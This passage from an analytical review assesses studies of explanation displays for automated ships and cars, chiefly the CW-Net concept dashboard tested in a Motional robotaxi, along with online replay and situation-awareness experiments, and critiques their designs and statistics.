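Each officer watched four traffic situations and decided whether to accept the manoeuvre proposed in each. They accepted it in 12 of the 16 cases. Three of the four refusals came in a situation with two oncoming ships, where the officers wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a different manoeuvre. The explanation may have clarified the system's choice, but it couldn't show options that the system had not evaluated.

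The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system. They were less positive about the effect on their reaction times, which Jose and colleagues interpret as a sign of higher workload. One officer paid little attention to the text in a simple encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times in complicated traffic.

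Jose and colleagues suggest letting supervisors request explanations when they need them. This may suit ships better than cars, because a ship's officer can have minutes to consider a manoeuvre. The study didn't test this, since the officers could pause and rewind the video, and the researchers measured neither gaze nor reaction time. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the text changed any of the 16 decisions.

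## Tests in real vehicles

A learned planner in a real car makes unscripted mistakes, and the person supervising it may have to guess the cause. In September 2026, Kenny and colleagues published a test of CW-Net, a concept dashboard, in a Motional robotaxi. A planner trained by inverse RL, rather than by trial and error, chose the car's path on a private track while a safety driver watched the dashboard, ready to take over.

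### How CW-Net works

The planner is a modified version of DriveIRL, trained on 80 hours of expert driving. Like DriveIRL, it picks the candidate path with the highest reward. A generator based on simple rules produces 143 of the 146 candidates, and a network that predicts the movement of traffic produces the other three. For each candidate, the planner combines its descriptions of the scene and the path into a list of numbers, z, which a final layer converts into the reward.

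Nobody can read z directly. Kenny and colleagues therefore removed the final layer and put two new parts in its place:

z → concept values c → new reward r′

The first part is a classifier that estimates how well each of eight or ten concepts fits, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second part calculates the reward from those values alone. Scene information can affect the choice of path only through the concept values, which is why Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful.

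They trained the two new parts together and left the rest of the network unchanged. Training reduced the average of two errors:

L = ½ (L_concept + L_trajectory)

The concept error rises when the classifier's output differs from the labels in the training data, for example on whether the car was within three metres of another vehicle. The trajectory error rises when the new reward layer scores another path above the original planner's choice. One version learned eight concepts from 500,000 driving scenarios, and another learned ten from three million.

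In simulated drives on nuPlan, a large planning benchmark, the modified planner's results differed from the original's by less than 1% on every measure. But when the original planner started from a standstill, it covered only 74% of the distance a human driver did and avoided collisions in only 81% of the tests.

The concept values do determine the planner's choice, but a supervisor can't read that choice off the dashboard. The dashboard shows the values for the winning path, while the choice depends on how they differ from the values for the other 145. Suppose that the reward were simply the "stopped vehicle" value plus twice the "slow" value, with these invented numbers:

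| Path | Stopped vehicle | Slow | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Continue | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The dashboard would show "approaching stopped vehicle" at 80%, although that value added 0.8 to both rewards and so didn't affect the choice. The real reward layer is a small neural network that can combine concepts, so a high value for a stopped vehicle might lead it to give slower paths higher rewards. The percentages alone don't show whether it did.

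The labels describe types of scenario, but all 146 paths start from the same scenario. If the classifier gave every path identical values, the reward layer could not choose between them, so the values probably carry some information about the paths beyond what the labels mean. Researchers who study concept-based networks call this leakage. It needn't harm the driving, but when a supervisor reads "slow: 70%", the planner may be using that number for more than slowness.

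Engineers could test a reading by changing one concept value for all the paths and seeing whether the planner chose a different path. On the track, Kenny and colleagues changed the car's surroundings or position instead.

### Three surprising events on a test track

A support engineer and a researcher rode with the safety driver. The driver drove manually between tests, switched on self-driving at the start of each one and took over if the car became unsafe. The dashboard showed a map with the detected objects, the planned path and the concept values as percentages. The researcher set only a general plan for each day, so nobody staged the surprises. Before and after drivers considered the concepts, the team recorded what they thought and what they predicted the car would do if something changed.

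In one event, the car repeatedly stopped shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the dashboard showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", which suggested that the cause was some parked cars. The driver took the wheel, moved the car further away from them and switched self-driving back on. The reading fell and the car drove on.

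The driver had tested the display's explanation by acting on it, which is better evidence than an opinion. But the concepts had no influence on the driving here, because Kenny and colleagues were using a simpler version of CW-Net, in which the original reward layer chose the path and a concept classifier ran beside it with the same z as input. They acknowledge that this version may be less faithful. Moving the car still supports the idea that the parked cars were responsible, but the event isn't evidence for explanations that determine the decision.

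At another spot, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. This time the concepts did influence the decision. The concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. The concept readings from the two runs differed by 7.37 on the paper's measure of distance, and the speeds by 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

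Removing the cone gave stronger evidence against the driver's explanation than for the dashboard's. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the planner matched the place with training scenarios that involved a stopped vehicle. The concept doesn't identify which feature of the place caused the match, so an engineer would still have to find it.

The driver also didn't need a dashboard to predict another stop at that spot, because they had already seen the car stop there. The correction matters more elsewhere, since a driver who thinks the cone caused the stop will be on guard near cones, while one who knows that the planner can register stopped vehicles that aren't there will expect sudden braking on an empty road. Across the test data, the car's speed tended to fall when this reading rose above 50%, so it might also serve as a warning, but the driver would have little time to use it if it peaks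 only just before the car brakes.

The cyclist tests are the most relevant to supervision because the car appeared to be driving well. The driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe, and the car stopped every time. According to MIT News, the driver assumed it stopped because it had detected the cyclist. But "close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

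Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive information about cyclists. It chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system braked when a collision was imminent.

This driver became more careful after a run of safe stops, which would normally make a driver more confident. The lower speeds are the only sign in the study that the display changed how someone used the automation. They are not a measured takeover, however, and no other driver repeated the tests without the concepts for comparison.

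The driver learned that something might be wrong, but not what was stopping the car. Tomov, a Motional engineer and a senior author of the study, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist tests contradict this, since the car braked repeatedly while the planner was choosing paths into the cyclist. An indicator of which system had commanded the brake would have shown the problem more directly.

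The map also showed the detected objects and the planned path, so the driver may have been able to see a path running into the cyclist there too. If so, a trajectory overlay alone could have given the warning. Kenny and colleagues connect the driver's caution with the concept reading, but the driver could see both displays, and the tests didn't separate their effects.

### Replaying the events online

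Three events can show that a display can correct a driver, but not how many people it would help. Kenny and colleagues therefore showed video replays of the events to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Participants chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, explained their prediction in writing, and rated their confidence. They then watched the same video with the concepts displayed and answered again.

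Before seeing the concepts, participants tended to make the same mistakes as the safety driver, which suggests that the driver's guesses were natural ones. After participants saw the concepts, beliefs about the cause improved for eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others. Improvement meant switching from the wrong reason to the right one, becoming more confident in the right reason, or becoming less confident in the wrong one.

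People whose beliefs improved also tended to make better predictions. GPT-5 compared each person's two written answers with the true cause and judged the second closer more often than the first. Among the experts, the link between better written answers and better predictions was not quite significant (p = 0.06), which is unsurprising with nine people.

The design made improvement likely. The replays used events in which the concepts had already proved informative on the track, and participants had only two reasons to choose from. A participant who had just seen "approaching stopped vehicle" rise on the screen could select that reason without being convinced by it. Part of the improvement may also have come from watching twice, as in Greydanus and colleagues' experiment.

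To make the predictions, participants had to go a step further and infer, for example, that the car would still stop if the cone were removed. The results suggest that people without professional experience can make such inferences from a concept display when asked to and given time to think.

### Situation awareness in Las Vegas recordings

Kenny and colleagues next tested the concepts on videos of public roads in Las Vegas, using a version of SAGAT adapted to the car's decisions. They recruited 100 people online and analysed 99 responses. One group of 51 saw the concept values, and a control group of 48 saw the car's speed and steering.

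Participants watched six videos of surprising behaviour, such as stopping unnecessarily, and six of unsurprising behaviour. After each video the screen went black and they answered six two-choice questions. Four were about perception (what information the car was using), one was about comprehension (why the car was acting as it was), and one was about projection (what it would do if something changed).

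The table gives Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Positive values favour the group that saw the concepts.

| Questions | Surprising events | Unsurprising events |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three differences in surprising events were significant. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.61 would mean the average person with the concepts did better than about 73% of the control group. None of the differences in unsurprising events was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

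With groups of this size, the comprehension difference for unsurprising events (d = −0.51) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01 before the correction. The correction is reasonable, since running several tests makes a chance finding more likely. But Kenny and colleagues go too far when they treat the lack of significance as confirmation that the concepts did no harm. Most driving is unsurprising, and a display that suggested wrong reasons for ordinary braking could slowly damage a supervisor's mental model. A larger study should look for this effect.

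The control group's display also made it easier for the concepts to show a benefit. It gave people speed and steering to read, which helped to equalise the effort, but almost no information about what the planner was responding to. Like Avetisyan and colleagues' written explanations, the concepts could supply some of the answers, such as whether the car was using information about pedestrians. The effect was largest for perception, where the display came closest to giving the answer, and smallest for projection, where people had to infer more. The projection result is therefore the most persuasive of the three, although its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 1.01.

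A more serious limitation is that, for safety, a human rather than the planner drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers then selected moments when the human's driving happened to resemble the planner's surprising behaviour on the track, such as being stuck beside other vehicles.

A person had stopped the car, so no explanation based on the planner could truly answer why it was stopping. The team knew how the planner had behaved in similar situations on the track, but couldn't tell from the recordings whether it would have done the same in Las Vegas. High scores show that participants could work out the intended answer from the concepts, but not that they understood what moved the car in the video.

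The public-road recordings are stronger evidence about the software. The pattern of concept values hardly changed between the track and Las Vegas, although the tests were more than a year apart and used different cars and different versions of the surrounding software. This consistency matters because a supervisor couldn't learn to use a display whose readings changed greatly from one car to the next.

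The recordings also suggest how little might happen on an ordinary drive. The researchers collected about an hour of data for the stopped-vehicle concept, 50 minutes for nearby vehicles and more than three hours for cyclists, but they met no cyclists and used pedestrians instead. The study used only six surprising events from these recordings, but these made up half of the videos that participants judged.

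### Concepts that are often wrong

CW-Net's concepts had an average recall of 77% and an average precision of 23% on driving data held back from training. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle in 30 of 1,000 moments. At these rates, the classifier would report a stopped vehicle about 100 times, of which 23 would be correct, and would miss seven real cases.

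The averages hide large differences between concepts. CW-Net's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.82 for "slow" and close to zero for "close to cyclist".

Kenny and colleagues reply that a poorly recognised concept can reveal a fault in the planner. If the planner has never learned to distinguish red lights from green, the concepts for them will be inaccurate, which may explain why the car fails to stop. They also expect better-trained planners to separate concepts more clearly, making low accuracy less common.

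The track events support this reply. Beside the cone, the stopped-vehicle reading did not match the road, but it apparently reflected the planner's state correctly. The cyclist reading stayed low because the planner was receiving no information about cyclists. An accuracy score that compares concepts with the road would count both readings as errors, although the team learned something important about the car from each.

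This is a better defence of CW-Net as a tool for engineers than as a display for drivers. An engineer can replay a recording to investigate a strange reading, but a driver who sees a low cyclist value can't tell whether the planner is ignoring the cyclist or the classifier has failed to identify one that the planner is taking into account. The driver in the cyclist tests was right to be cautious, but a low reading alone could not have shown which was happening. If most reports of a stopped vehicle are false and the car usually drives on normally, drivers may learn to ignore the reading even when it matters.

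The percentages are also hard to interpret. Using the track data, the researchers set the threshold at 94% for "close to another vehicle", but at 50% for stopped vehicles and pedestrians. A driver could not tell from the percentage alone that 80% is below the threshold for the first concept but well above it for the other two.

The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that, according to the project's website, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and a production display would have to avoid distracting them. Designers could replace each percentage with a word that lights up when its concept passes the right threshold. This would be quicker to read, but a driver might not notice that a word was missing, which was the important clue in the cyclist tests. The display could also mark any cyclist that the perception system has detected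 but the planner's concepts don't reflect.

Neither the track tests nor the online studies measured how soon anyone took over. They also didn't compare CW-Net with a saliency map or with a planned path alone. Kenny and colleagues explain that they knew of no other method that builds readable explanations into a planner trained by inverse RL, and that they wanted a general comparison between concepts and no explanation. That is a reasonable aim for a first test, but a company choosing a dashboard would need to know whether the concepts add anything when drivers can already see the map and the path.

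Researchers could test on a track whether seeing the concepts affects when drivers intervene, without putting a cyclist at risk. One group would see the map and path, and another would also see the concepts. Both would supervise the same planner as it approached a dummy cyclist, with the backup brake active. The researchers could record how far from the dummy each driver intervened, and how often drivers intervened when the planner had chosen a safe path.

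### Passengers on real roads

*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) compared visual formats in real vehicles, but a human driver stood in for the automation. The participants rode as passengers and saw the graphics through mixed-reality equipment. A "perception" display coloured objects such as buses, bicycles and pedestrians, an "attention" display showed a heat map, and some displays combined the two. The graphics appeared either all the time or only when the traffic seemed risky. MIT CSAIL, whose director was one of the researchers, reports seven display conditions.

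The perception display improved passengers' ratings of usability, trust, safety and situation awareness without adding to their mental burden. Kim and colleagues also found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to time the explanations, particularly when passengers were overloaded with information. According to MIT CSAIL, showing the perception display continuously reduced anxiety, and showing the combined display only occasionally increased confidence.

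These findings agree with the video studies in which people liked seeing the objects a car had detected. They add evidence from moving vehicles, where passengers feel the braking and know the traffic is real. But the measures of trust, safety and awareness were passengers' own perceptions, and the passengers were not responsible for catching mistakes.

The heat map, like the map that Shleibik and colleagues proposed, marked hazards rather than the causes of a driving agent's decisions. According to MIT CSAIL, it came from a network that was trained on car-crash data and had no part in the human driver's choices.

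Two of the researchers later drew a broader conclusion. In *Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles*, Kim and Kim (2025) report that passengers need to understand what a car is doing rather than why, and that perception displays worked better than abstract attention heat maps. If the evidence about "why" comes from maps like the one in the 2023 study, it shows only that passengers got less from a hazard map than from coloured objects, not that they would have no use for the real reason. In the cone event, "approaching stopped vehicle" was a reason that a driver could understand at a glance.

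The same group used a hidden driver again in *TimelyTale* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), so passengers believed the car was driving itself. The passengers said when they wanted an explanation and what they wanted to know. The researchers collected 15.2 hours of data, including the car's movements, thermal images of passengers' faces and the pressure on their seats. When they trained models to predict the requests, the most useful data were the car's movements and the passengers' physical responses.

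If a sudden movement prompts the request, the explanation will usually arrive after the car has acted. That may suit a passenger who wants reassurance, but it would often be too late for a safety driver.

Kim and colleagues defend the use of hidden drivers by citing an experiment that found no significant difference in passengers' perceptions or behaviour between real automation and a human imitating it. This is some reason to trust the method for studying how passengers react to a ride, but not for studying the errors of a learned planner.

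### Displays in production cars

Motional's engineers have published comprehension data for their own display, but not for one in a production car. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, which were part of the reason there was behavior for CW-Net to explain. Drivers of cars already on sale use different displays with different automation, so the results can't show how well those drivers understand their displays.

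The other experiments with drivers and passengers used research prototypes too, so they don't show whether any carmaker has published comprehension or intervention data for a display it sells. Useful data would include how often drivers correctly predicted the car's next action, how early they intervened and how many errors they missed, with the display on and off.
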